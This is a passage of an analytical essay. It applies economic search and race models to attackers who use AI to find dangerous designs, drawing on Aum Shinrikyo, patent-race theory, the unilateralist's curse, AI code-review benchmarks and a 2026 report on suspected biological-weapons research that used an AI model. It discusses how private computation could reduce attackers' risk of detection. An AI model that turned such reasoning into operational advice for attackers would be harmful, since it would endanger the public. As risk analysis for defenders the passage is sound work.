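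Economists have used the same mathematics to explain why more research does not always produce more inventions. In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, Kortum (1997) reports that US research employment grew sixfold over four decades while patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant. In his model, researchers draw new techniques from a probability distribution, and breakthroughs become harder to find as the existing technology improves, so it takes a growing number of researchers to keep breakthroughs coming at the same rate.

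Agrawal and colleagues explain that Kortum's model can produce steady exponential growth if the distribution is Pareto and the number of draws rises fast enough. Later work by Jones shows that thinner-tailed distributions can also produce exponential growth if the number of possible combinations grows explosively. But this requires someone to evaluate all those combinations, which Agrawal and colleagues consider unrealistic where testing is costly, so they concentrate on ranking.

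### Reopening exhausted fields

In Evenson and Kislev's model, progress can stop because each improvement in the best known technique makes another trial less likely to beat it, until the expected gain no longer covers the cost of the trial. The best known technique corresponds to an attacker's fallback. Evenson and Kislev call such a field technologically exhausted, but they stress that "exhaustion is an economic phenomenon". If trials become cheaper, people start searching the field again.

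If returns follow an exponential distribution and every trial costs the same, making trials a hundred times cheaper raises the level at which it is no longer worth continuing by 4.6 times the distribution's mean. Researchers could also make further search worthwhile by finding a better or more varied set of candidates. The International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines did this by collecting 15,000 varieties of rice, which gave breeders a much wider range of genetic material.

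A type of attack that experts abandoned years ago may therefore still include workable designs that were too expensive to find at the time. AI could make it worth searching again by lowering the cost of trials or by suggesting candidates that earlier searchers didn't have.

### How AI can make researchers less ambitious

AI may also change how far beyond existing knowledge people search. Gans (2025), in *A Quest for AI Knowledge*, studies this by extending a model by Christoph Carnehl and Johannes Schneider. In their model, questions lie along a line and neighbouring questions tend to have similar answers, so a known answer helps people guess nearby answers. The guesses get worse with distance, and people act on a guess only if its variance, a measure of uncertainty, is no more than a threshold q.

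A scientist who answers a question at a distance d beyond existing knowledge creates a benefit of

d − d²/(6q)

for distances up to 3q. A more distant answer opens up a larger range of questions, but leaves people less sure about the questions in between. Distant questions also cost more to answer, so without AI scientists choose a distance between 2q and 3q.

Gans then gives decision-makers an AI system that can perfectly answer any question between two known answers, as long as those answers are close enough together. Within that range, it removes the uncertainty and the benefit rises to d. If the gap is any larger, the system doesn't help. Scientists earn rewards according to how useful their discoveries are to decision-makers, so they consider the system's range when they choose a question.

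Suppose q is 10 and research costs almost nothing. Without AI, the scientist chooses a distance of about 30, which has a benefit of 30 − 900/60 = 15. If the AI system has a range of 10, staying within it would give a benefit of only 10, so the scientist ignores it. If the range is 20, the scientist moves closer to existing knowledge, from 30 to 20, because the benefit there is now 20. If the range is 40, the scientist chooses a distance of 40. Improving the AI system therefore has no effect on novelty at first, then reduces it, then increases it.

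Gans concludes that the middle stage exists only if research is cheap enough, but the model's assumptions seem to imply that it exists whatever research costs. If the AI system's range is just short of the distance a scientist would have chosen, the scientist can move slightly closer, losing almost no novelty and removing all the uncertainty in between. Gans doesn't regard the lost novelty as a failure, because the scientist gets more reliable answers in return.

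Attackers could respond similarly. An AI system that is reliable only near known methods might encourage them to produce variations on those methods, even if it also makes more distant ones somewhat easier to explore. A more capable system could later lead them further from known methods. The comparison is loose, because the scientists in Gans's model work to benefit other people who use AI, whereas attackers mostly want to use their discoveries themselves.

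Gans also assumes that AI can fill gaps between known answers but cannot extend knowledge beyond them. That assumption is hard to reconcile with GPT-6 Astra's solutions to open problems in mathematics and computer science. If AI can help with distant questions directly, searchers have less reason to stay close to what they know, and the middle stage may be short or not happen.

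## Many searchers and races to be first

Defenders usually care more about whether anyone finds a dangerous design than about whether a particular attacker does. Twenty people who each have a small chance of finding one can together have a large chance, but only if they look in different places. Rivals also affect one another's choices when the first to succeed takes most of the reward.

### Independent attempts

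Suppose N people each make one attempt, and each attempt works with probability p regardless of the others. All of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 0.5%, this comes to 39% for 100 attempts and 99.3% for 1,000.

Many searches last for years, so it is often easier to work with a *hazard rate*, h, the chance per unit of time that a searcher who has not yet succeeded does so. If the rate stays constant, one searcher succeeds within t years with probability 1 − e^(−ht), and at least one of N independent searchers does so with probability

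1 − e^(−Nht)

A searcher who succeeds at a rate of 2% a year has a 9.5% chance of succeeding within five years. With twenty such searchers, the chance that at least one succeeds in that time is 86%, and the average wait for the first success falls from 50 years to two and a half.

Only the combined rate Nh matters here, so doubling the number of searchers has the same effect as doubling the speed of each one. AI may do both. If it raised the number of searchers from twenty to forty and each one's rate of success from 2% to 4% a year, the chance that at least one succeeds within a year would rise from 33% to 80%. A trial that measured only how much AI helps each person would miss the increase in the number of searchers.

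The formula also assumes that searchers fail independently. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that the design is possible, and that if it is, each searcher has a hazard rate of 4%. One searcher's chance of success within five years is then 9.1%, almost the same as before. The chance that at least one of twenty searchers succeeds is 49% instead of 86%, and adding more searchers can't raise it above 50%. So an analyst who knows one attacker's chance of success can't work out the chance for a group without also knowing why attackers fail.

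### Following the same list

People who ask the same AI model where to look may all get the same answer. Suppose there are 1,000 avenues, each with a 0.5% chance of working, and twenty attackers can each test ten. An avenue that works for one attacker works for all. If they choose at random, they test about 182 different avenues between them. Each attacker has a 5% chance of success, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 60%.

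Now suppose an AI system picks out ten avenues that each have a 5% chance of working, and gives all twenty attackers the same list. Each attacker's chance of success rises to 40%. But because they all test the same avenues, the chance that anyone succeeds is also 40%, which is lower than before.

Defenders may still be worse off. The twenty attackers now succeed or fail together, and the average number who succeed rises from about one to eight. The shared list makes the damage less likely if a single success does all of it, but if each success adds the same amount of harm, the expected harm is about eight times as large.

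A shared list also makes it harder to learn from a long period without attacks. In the example where the design has a 50% chance of being impossible, five years of failure by twenty independent searchers would raise that chance to 98%. If all twenty had searched the same places in the same order, their failure would be no more informative than one searcher's, and the chance would rise only to 55%.

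### How similar language models' ideas are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared more than 70 language models' answers to open-ended questions. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how closely the lists matched, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

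Those scores are less striking than they look. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the scores for answers to unrelated questions, which are typically about 0.11. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that two answers to the same question score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, largely because they share a subject and format. Some convergence remains after allowing for this, since the models' answers scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs of answers with different ideas did.

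Counting ideas avoids the problem with the scores. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models 50 times each for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. Many rarer comparisons made up the rest. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve subjects they tried. People are fond of the river metaphor too, so a fair test would need human answers to the same request. Across the twelve subjects, the most effective rewordings of the request reduced the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a labelling model could classify.

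Research ideas are closer to what an attacker would want. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), Bisht, Kumar and colleagues asked 12 models from four companies for hypotheses that would extend about 100 published papers. For materials papers, ten hypotheses amounted to 2.9 distinct ones when they came from one model and only 3.6 when they came from ten different models. For biology papers, the figures were 2.6 and 3.1.

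The result suggests that ten searchers with ten different models would explore only a slightly wider range of ideas than one. It may understate the difference, because the method has the same weakness of counting distinct hypotheses from similarity scores. Ten hypotheses that all score 0.7 against one another would count as only 3.2, even if each expressed a different idea.

In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) compared ideas from nine models with those in 11,683 published papers. They worked out which earlier studies had probably inspired each paper, then asked the models for a new idea based on the same studies. Only 12% of the human ideas started from a need to connect separate lines of work, compared with 47% to 64% of the models' ideas, depending on the model. All nine models showed this tendency, so combining them would not reproduce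 the range of human ideas. However, the classification has only seven types of motivation, and two ideas of the same type can lead to quite different designs. The human ideas had also passed peer review, while the models' ideas were first attempts.

A single model's suggestions can also differ in detail but come from only a few fields. In *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026), 57% to 66% of about 150 proposed solutions to research problems were unique, but they drew on only seven or eight fields. Prompting the model to reason by analogy produced more variety.

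### Flaws that every model misses

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave eight AI reviewers 265 code changes that had each introduced a known security flaw (*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*). The best reviewer found 207 of the flaws, the top three together found 238, and all eight together found 242. If the reviewers had missed flaws independently, fewer than one flaw would be expected to get past all eight, but 23 did.

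Similar training could explain this, but so could flaws that are hard for any reviewer to find, or a grading system that wrongly rejected some correct answers. Yang and colleagues could not separate these explanations. But one of the eight models, run with different security software around it, found six of the flaws that all eight reviewers had missed. So people using the same model won't necessarily miss the same flaws.

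*HoF-Bench* (2026) gives more reason to expect some variety in what searchers find. It tested ten smaller or cheaper models on real flaws that AI had already discovered. Repeated scans found more of the flaws, and spreading the same number of scans across different models found more still, because each model missed some flaws that others caught. Even so, all ten models found the same 21 flaws and missed the same 11.

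People who maintain widely used software now see different searchers finding the same bugs. Willy Tarreau, who helps maintain the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, wrote in a comment quoted by Willison (2026) that every day different people were reporting the same bug, which "never happened before". Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained of "enormous duplication" from people using the same tools, according to the news site Slashdot. Lang (2026), an engineer at the software company Red Hat, described independent groups finding the same flaw before its fix was public. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bagnall (2026) estimated that perhaps a third of valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, are reported more than once.

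Duplicates can appear because searchers think alike or because many people search a small area thoroughly. If every flaw in Samba were equally easy to find and people searched independently, Bagnall's figure would imply that they had already found just over half of all the flaws. If they keep finding the same easy flaws, far more could remain.

None of these measurements shows how many independent searchers a group of twenty is equivalent to. If twenty attackers, each with a hazard rate of 2% a year, were equivalent to only three independent ones, the chance that at least one succeeds within five years would be 26% instead of 86%.

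### Patent races

So far, one attacker's success has taken nothing away from the others. Economists have studied the opposite case in models of patent races, where the first firm to make an invention wins the whole prize. In Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), each firm pays an amount x at the start, which buys it a hazard rate h. Its expected profit is

Vh / (a + h + r) − x

V is the value of the prize when the firm wins it, a is the combined hazard rate of its rivals, and r is the interest rate. The race is still open at time t with probability e^(−(a + h)t), and a prize won at that time is worth Ve^(−rt) today. The first term is the product of h, this probability and this value, added up over all times.

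Lee and Wilde (1980), in a paper with the same main title, changed one assumption. In their version the firm pays a fixed cost F to enter, then x per year until somebody wins. The expected profit becomes

(Vh − x) / (a + h + r) − F

One of Loury's main results is that when firms pay their costs up front, each puts in less effort as the number of rivals grows. Lee and Wilde showed that this reverses with running costs, so more rivals lead each firm to put in more effort.

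Suppose the prize is worth $1,000,000, the interest rate is 10% a year, and there is no entry fee. A searcher can work slowly, with a hazard rate of 10% a year, or fast, at 20%. Every rival works fast. The table shows the searcher's expected profit.

| Cost of working slowly or fast | One rival: slow | One rival: fast | Nine rivals: slow | Nine rivals: fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 or $120,000 up front | $230,000 | $280,000 | $30,000 | −$25,000 |
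| $10,000 or $100,000 a year | $225,000 | $200,000 | $45,000 | $48,000 |

Working fast instead of slowly raises the searcher's chance of winning, which is worth $150,000 against one rival and $45,000 against nine. If the costs are up front, the extra speed costs $100,000 however many rivals there are, so working fast is worthwhile only against one. If the costs are annual, they stop when somebody wins, which happens much sooner with nine rivals. The expected extra cost is then $175,000 against one rival and $43,000 against nine, so working fast is worthwhile only against nine.

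AI rented by the hour is mostly a running cost, while a laboratory is mostly an up-front cost. A shift towards rented AI could therefore make rivalry increase each searcher's effort where it used to reduce it. But this assumes that searchers stop paying once someone else wins, and they may not learn of the win because an attacker who finds a useful flaw has good reason to keep it secret.

With more searchers, the first success can also come sooner even if each one slows down. Two fast searchers have a combined hazard rate of 40% a year, while ten slow ones have a combined rate of 100%.

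Rivalry can also keep people out of a race. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* describes a race in which firms become more likely to succeed as they gain experience. If both firms would lose money by staying in until one succeeded, the follower would give up even if the leader had only a tiny head start. Cheaper search could remove that loss and bring back attackers who had given up because a rival was ahead.

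### Why a race favours long shots

Suppose three rivals are certain to finish at date 5. If a fourth searcher also finishes then, and ties are broken at random, it wins a quarter of the time. If it instead tries a method that is equally likely to finish at date 2 or date 12, it wins half the time, even though its average finish, date 7, is later. Finishing at date 12 is no worse for the fourth searcher than finishing at date 6, because both lose.

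Without rivals, the same person would probably choose the certain method. With a prize of $100 and an interest rate of 10% per period, the certain method, which finishes at date 5, is worth $62 today and the gamble is worth $57. Against three rivals, the certain method is worth $16 and the gamble is worth $41.

With more rivals, a searcher can gain from gambles that are less likely to succeed. Against 19 rivals who will all finish at date 5, a searcher who copies them wins 5% of the time. Any gamble with a better than 5% chance of finishing before date 5 improves those odds.

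A race also lowers the value of an attacker's fallback. An attacker with a known method worth $900,000 needed a 10% chance of success to justify spending $10,000 on a new avenue that would pay $1,000,000. If three rivals are racing to use the same method and only one of the four attackers can profit, the method is worth $225,000 to each on average. The chance of success needed to justify the search then falls to 1.3%, provided the attacker doesn't have to share the new avenue's payoff too.

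Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, asked whether competing firms take more risks than is good for society. In their example, the quality of one firm's invention is equally likely to fall anywhere between 4 and 5. Its rival can choose the same range or a wider one, from 3 to 6, with the same average. The better invention wins, and its owner earns an amount equal to its quality.

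The rival wins half the time with either range, but its wins are worth more with the wider one, so its expected payoff rises from 2.33 to 2.61. The first firm's payoff falls from 2.33 to 2.28. Society uses only the better invention, so it gains the rival's increase minus the first firm's loss, about 0.22. The rival gains 0.28, so it would be willing to pay more for the risky project than the project is worth to society.

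This result holds only if very good outcomes are likely enough. Dasgupta and Maskin proved it for distributions in which large outcomes do not become rare too quickly. Neither the exponential nor the Pareto distribution meets their condition, although the result might still hold for them.

Other economists reached different conclusions under different assumptions. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, found that competition could make research too fast while leaving firms too cautious. Klette and de Meza (1986), in *Is the Market Biased Against Risky R&D?*, found instead that firms are never more cautious than is best for society, and may take more risks, when early and late finishes are distributed symmetrically around the average. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, found that whether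 firms are too cautious depends on how lopsided the distribution of results is.

These economists compare firms' choices with what would be best for a society that wants the invention. For a dangerous design, the more useful comparison is between an attacker with rivals and one without. The example with dates 2 and 12 shows that a race can make a long shot the better choice, but not how often real attackers face such a choice.

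### When rivals choose the same long shot

If all four searchers in that example gamble on different methods, the first finishes at date 2 unless all four are unlucky, and the average first finish is at date 2.6, much earlier than 5. If all four follow the same AI system's advice and gamble on the same method, they all finish together at either date 2 or date 12, and the average is 7. Suzuki (2010) makes the general point that a winner-take-all prize can slow problem solving if everyone takes a risk and every risky method fails.

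But a searcher who noticed that rivals were all using one method would have a reason to choose another. If three rivals were gambling on the same method, a fourth searcher would win half the time by using the certain one and only a quarter of the time by joining them. Competition can therefore spread searchers across different methods as well as encourage them to take risks.

Economists disagree about whether competition pushes firms more toward similar projects or different ones. Dasgupta and Maskin argue that competitors choose projects that are too similar. A firm that tries a different approach makes it more likely that somebody will succeed if its rivals fail, but it ignores the benefit to those rivals. Their main model also assumes that unusual projects cost more. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee find that neither firms nor society cares about similarity for its own sake. Letina (2016) finds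 in *The road not taken* that stronger competition increases the variety of projects.

AI's effect on attackers may depend largely on which approaches it makes easier. Attackers have more reason to crowd into the obvious approaches if those are mainly what AI makes easier. If AI reduces the extra effort that unusual approaches take, attackers can more easily avoid competing with their rivals.

### Which attackers are in a race

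Searchers are in a race only if there is a reward for being first and they know, or at least suspect, that they have rivals. Thieves looking for the same flaw are fairly close to this. The first to use it may empty the accounts, and may alert defenders, who are also racing to fix it. But several thieves can sometimes use the same flaw before anyone notices, so the first doesn't always get everything.

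Scientists are a clearer case. Dasgupta and Maskin write that "in science priority is the prize", because the second person to make a discovery adds little and gets little credit. They quote the biologist Peter Medawar's view that if James Watson and Francis Crick had not found the structure of DNA, Linus Pauling would almost certainly have found it soon after. A scientist who intends no harm could therefore feel pressure to pursue risky research before a competitor does, and perhaps to neglect safety.

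Rival states may also gain a temporary advantage by developing a weapon first. But the state that loses the race still has reason to continue, if only to deter the winner. Being first is probably only part of the weapon's value to a state, so states have less incentive to gamble on long shots than they would if only the winner benefited.

The analogy is doubtful for lone terrorists. Someone who wants to cause harm loses little, apart from some notoriety, if a stranger does so first. They have no reason to prefer a risky method just because it might succeed first, and will often do best with the most dependable one available. The model of independent attempts fits better, if it allows for people who follow the same advice.

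In that model, the first success doesn't end the search. Twenty independent attackers with a hazard rate of 2% a year would produce an average of 1.9 successes in five years if each stopped after one. The true number could be higher, because once an attack becomes public, everyone else knows it can be done. Dasgupta and Maskin cite an estimate from a history of the transistor that, by the end of 1947, perhaps 25 organisations could have made one just from knowing it was possible.

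## How malicious and careless actors differ from the model

Pandora, the searcher in Weitzman's model, knows the cost, chance and payoff of every box and cares only about her average gain. Few people looking for ways to do harm fit this model. Some pick a weapon because it fascinates their leader, and many never look beyond the methods they know. Scientists who intend no harm may correctly weigh the consequences for themselves but leave out the largest harm, because an accident would mostly hurt other people.

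### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Danzig, Sageman and Leighton (*Aum Shinrikyo*, 2011) drew on long interviews with members, some of them on death row, to study how the cult developed its weapons.

Few terrorist groups have searched as widely or had as much to spend as Aum Shinrikyo. According to Laser Wars' *A Japanese Doomsday Cult's Secret Search for Laser Weapons*, the cult had more than $1 billion in assets and over 300 scientists and engineers. It organised itself into ministries, each with a weapons programme. Bleek writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that it was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Members went to an archive in Serbia to read about machines that would supposedly cause earthquakes, and the cult bought land in Australia hoping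 to find uranium. Bleek also writes that the cult had a short attention span and little patience with technical problems.

Aum Shinrikyo's aims help to explain why it searched so widely for weapons. After a humiliating defeat in Japan's 1990 parliamentary elections, the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, turned from preparing to survive an apocalypse to trying to start one. Ordinary weapons could not do that, so they had little value by the cult's own standards, and even unlikely alternatives could seem worth trying.

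Aum Shinrikyo chose badly among those avenues. Asahara settled on one of its first weapons after asking his followers which poison was the most potent. In effect, he ranked the avenues by payoff and ignored their cost and probability of success. He may have had no good estimate of that probability. Auster and Che think people often lack one when their options are complex and unfamiliar.

Danzig and colleagues, whose main observations Wittes (2011) reprinted in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo*, blame some of the cult's bad choices on its structure. Its hierarchy made weapons programmes easy to start and pay for, but gave control of them to people poorly placed to judge them. The leaders also did most of the important work themselves. This kept the programmes secret but kept them from using other members' skills, so many of the 300 scientists probably contributed little.

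The cult did respond to failure. Its biological programme apparently harmed nobody, and it eventually switched to the chemical weapons it had been developing in parallel. Asahara even decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. A rational searcher would do roughly the same, lowering its estimate after repeated failures and trying another avenue. But repeated accidents in both programmes did not stop either one. Danzig and colleagues conclude that a group's failures may be a warning that it will succeed if it persists.

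### Why most groups keep to guns and bombs

Most terrorist groups explore far less. They have relied on guns and bombs for more than a century, according to The National Interest's *Low-Tech Terrorism*. *Adversary Group Decision-Making Regarding Choice of Attack Methods* (Knight, Keane and Murphy, 2017) notes that conventional methods are easier to plan and prepare, although an unfamiliar one may surprise defenders and do more damage. Simple methods are also usually cheaper and easier to obtain, as Modern War Institute's *What the Hezbollah Pager Attack Reminds Us About the Logic and Risks* points out.

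The model predicts that a group with a good fallback has little to gain from an approach that will probably fail. For a group that wants publicity for a political cause, a bomb is a good fallback because it already achieves most of what the group wants. But if AI makes search easy enough, such a group may try some approaches that only a group like Aum Shinrikyo would have tried before.

Groups may also keep to familiar methods because they lack the skill to use others. An article on terrorists' use of drones, published by GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, describes groups as innovating when they have both the intent and the technical capacity. If most groups have the intent but lack the capacity, AI could change their behaviour more than the fall in cost alone suggests.

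Researchers writing in Lawfare argue that early failures with a new technology are poor predictors of later results. They discuss an attacker whose homemade weapons, some 3D-printed, jammed three times. In their account, violent groups often fail with a technology at first and later become far more proficient, while governments respond late. If so, attackers' caution depends partly on timing. The few groups that already want to explore may be the first to use cheap AI search for new weapons, and others may follow once somebody has shown that a method works.

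### More people past the point of attacking

Lower costs can also change the *attempt rate*, the share of capable people who try an attack in a given year. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) explains how cheaper AI could raise it. The paper is about the falling cost of adapting AI models that anyone can download, but its reasoning applies to other costs too.

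In the model, everyone in a population has some motive to attack. Each person's net benefit from attacking is what the attack is worth to them minus everything it would cost them. A curve shows how many people have each level of net benefit, and those above zero attack. If costs fall, the whole curve moves to the right and more people attack, even though nobody has become more hostile.

The effect depends on how many people have a net benefit just below zero. Suppose net benefit follows a bell curve among 10,000 would-be attackers, with an average three standard deviations below zero. About 14 of them attack. If costs fall by half a standard deviation, that number more than quadruples, to 62. If the average had started only one standard deviation below zero, the same fall in costs would have less than doubled the number of attackers, from about 1,590 to 3,090. So attacks that hardly anyone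 now considers worthwhile could increase most in proportion, although the total would still be small.

Nobody has measured the real curve, and its far end, which matters most for rare attacks, may not look like a bell curve. Still, the argument only requires that cost discourages some people who would otherwise attack, not that everyone calculates carefully.

Chan and colleagues recognise that cheaper AI also helps defenders, who could use it to watch for attackers or retaliate against them. This would raise the cost of attacking and shift the curve back to the left. They think attackers' costs would still fall overall, but accept that better defences might reduce total harm even if the number of attacks rises.

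### The risk of being caught

Physical trials involve purchases, premises and sometimes accidents that other people notice. If each trial independently has a 5% chance of alerting the authorities, the chance that at least one of 60 trials alerts them is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. An attacker who expects to need hundreds of trials will therefore probably be caught before finishing them.

Weitzman suggested in a footnote how to include this kind of risk. He had in mind a catastrophic accident that wipes out the searcher's rewards and ends the search, but an arrest has much the same effect. If b is the chance of getting through one attempt without such a disaster, the reservation price of an avenue that either works or fails becomes

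z = (bpR − c) / (bp + 1 − b)

An avenue that costs $100 and has a 0.5% chance of paying $1,000,000 has a reservation price of $980,000 if there is no risk of arrest. A 5% risk of arrest lowers it to about $85,000. Anyone who already has a method worth more than that does better not to try the avenue, because they would lose the existing method too if arrested. Making the attempt free would raise the reservation price only to about $87,000.

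Even an attacker with an unlimited supply of such avenues and nothing to lose has only a 9% chance of succeeding before being arrested. But if the attacker can screen candidates on a private computer and raise the success rate of physical trials from 0.5% to 5%, that chance rises to 49%. Private computation could therefore make detection less protective, even if every physical trial is just as visible. Computation isn't always private, though, because a company that provides an AI system over the internet may be able to see what its users are doing.

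Fear of detection affected Aum Shinrikyo's weapons work. Bleek writes that the cult avoided legitimate suppliers, apparently because investigators could have traced its purchases. After police arrested three of its leaders in 1990 over a fraudulent land purchase, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its chemical and biological weapons facilities, which the police did not know about. It revived its biological programme only in 1992. Danzig and colleagues conclude that even occasional police action, or the expectation of it, greatly disrupted the cult's work.

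But people can notice suspicious activity and still fail to stop it. When neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings, the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. According to a newspaper column that Wittes quotes, the police had evidence that the cult was making chemical weapons but could not prosecute, because no Japanese law specifically banned making poison gas.

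The 95% figure also depends on detection being independent across trials. Suppose there is a 50% chance that nobody is watching, and a 10% chance of detection per trial if somebody is. The average risk on any one trial is still 5%, but an attacker would get through 60 trials unnoticed about half the time.

### Accidents that harm other people

The accident in Weitzman's footnote harms only the searcher, but careless actors can do far more damage than they suffer themselves. Lower search costs can also lead them to start projects they would once have considered a waste of money.

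Suppose a project costs $1,000 and has a 1% chance of earning its owner $1,000,000. Its expected value to the owner is 0.01 × 1,000,000 − 1,000 = $9,000. It also has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing an accident that does $1 billion of harm to other people, so the expected harm is $100,000, about eleven times the owner's expected gain. An owner who ignores this harm will go ahead. If the project had cost $20,000, the owner would have expected to lose $10,000 and would not have started, so the high cost would have protected the public even though no one intended it to.

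Making the owner pay for accidents may not replace that protection. The owner would stop if they expected to pay more than 9% of the $1 billion harm, but few people could pay that much. If the owner has only $1,000,000 to lose, the risk of an accident lowers the project's expected value by just $100, to $8,900. Compulsory insurance against the full harm would work better, because a fair premium would be $100,000, more than the project is worth.

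The owner may be right to go ahead. A successful project might produce a new medicine. If that were worth more than $10.1 million to society, the benefits would outweigh the risk on average, but a careless actor doesn't compare the two.

Accidents like this have happened. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) mentions a deadly outbreak caused by a Soviet weapons laboratory in Sverdlovsk, and cites genetic evidence that the 1977–78 influenza epidemic probably came from a research laboratory.

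### The unilateralist's curse

A group of people who care about everyone's interests can still take too many risks if each of them can act alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that the person who most overestimates a project's value is the most likely to go ahead with it. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, and one landowner, Thomas Austin, released some in 1859 because he thought a few would do little harm. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

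In their model, N people each estimate a project's true value V, and each estimate includes an independent random error. Anyone whose estimate is above zero goes ahead. If F(x) is the chance that an error is smaller than x, the chance that at least one person goes ahead is

1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose V is −1, so the project is harmful, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person goes ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person goes ahead is 50% with four people and 97% with twenty. If AI lets twenty laboratories attempt something that only four could before, the harmful project becomes almost certain to happen, even though no laboratory has become more selfish or less careful.

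Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should discuss the decision or defer to the group. They could also require a higher estimate of the project's value before acting alone. If projects' true values vary around zero as much as people's errors do, the best threshold for four people is an estimate of 1 instead of 0. The chance that somebody starts the harmful project then falls from 50% to 9%. However, a good project with a true value of 1 also becomes less likely to go ahead, doing so 94% of the time instead of almost always.

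To set the threshold, people need to know roughly how many others could act, which is difficult if searchers work in secret. Discussing a dangerous idea may also be risky. If everyone relies on the same AI system to judge the risks, their errors will no longer be independent. In the extreme case where all four share the same error, the chance that anyone starts the harmful project falls back to 16%, but in those cases all four start it.

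### Races that reward cutting safety

A race can make people less careful even when they understand the danger. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, two states compete to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and its performance in the race is its research capability minus its safety level. The winner uses the technology, which works with probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster for both states.

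The state that performs better doesn't always win. If a state is ahead in performance by an amount L, it wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−mL))

where m measures how decisive the race is. When m is small, luck matters a lot. When m is large, a small lead almost guarantees victory.

Suppose the two states are equally capable, both have a safety level of 0.9, and each values its own success at 1 and its rival's at 0. Each wins half the time, so its expected payoff is 0.45. If m is 10 and one state cuts its safety level to 0.8, its chance of winning rises to 73% and its payoff to 0.58. Its rival then has a reason to cut safety too, and the cuts continue until both are at 0.2, where the chance of disaster is 80%. If m is 1, the same cut raises the chance of winning only to 52% and lowers the payoff to 0.42, so neither state cuts safety.

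Hostility between the states also affects whether they reduce safety. If each state values its rival's success at 80% of its own, neither gains by reducing its safety level from 1, even when m is 10.

States that learn they are far apart in a race compete less, but those that learn they are close may cut back drastically on safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the race is safer when each side's capability is public knowledge than when it is private, except when the race is very decisive. Mistaken beliefs about rivals have also driven real weapons programmes. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, whose disclosures helped to start Britain's atomic bomb project, later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Albert Einstein said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

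Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to be less decisive when success depends on finding one workable idea among many. If AI makes this search more predictable, the better-equipped side may win more reliably, which could encourage both sides to cut back on safety.

In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but a real laboratory can have an accident long before anyone wins. In a version of the model where both sides affect the risk, the race becomes more dangerous as the eventual loser's share of that influence grows.

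### Five biology cases from 2026

Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether someone doing dangerous research is malicious, careless or neither. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used its AI model Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. Three involved viruses and two toxins. The research in all five cases also had possible legitimate uses, such as vaccines, medicines or a better understanding of disease.

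Claude's contribution varied. In one case, the user had access only to weaker models, which Anthropic estimated gave limited help, mostly clerical work on data analysis and study design. In another, a newer model drafted a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and experimental design. That saves a lot of time in developing an idea, but none of the cases shows how much laboratory work followed from Claude's help.

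Anthropic knows that the users were working scientists, that several had state support and that they used Claude from places where the company doesn't offer it. One proposal involved work at a military research institute. In another case, the researcher told Claude to keep some descriptions in progress reports vague. Anthropic states, "We do not assert that they intended harm." Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, called the situation "incredibly nuanced" in an interview for The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

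Gregory Koblentz, an outside biodefence scholar quoted by Gounder (2026) in *Anthropic report*, also cautioned that nobody could determine from these cases whether the research was connected to a state weapons programme. Secrecy can be a sign of such a programme, but the scientists may have wanted the same tools as their colleagues elsewhere. Armed forces also fund ordinary research on infectious diseases to protect their troops.

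A scientist's intentions may not reveal the purpose of the research either. Anthropic points to the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of people, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Someone who doesn't want to harm anyone can be searching on behalf of an organisation that does.

The five cases can't show how common such research is, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones. It separately reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic does not present the five cases as evidence of an imminent threat.

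Koblentz said that to judge whether research belongs to a weapons programme, he would look at the scientist's publications, the institution's affiliations, the funding source and other evidence that the country has such a programme. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, partly to protect the scientists, so outsiders cannot make those checks.

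## What an AI search costs in software security

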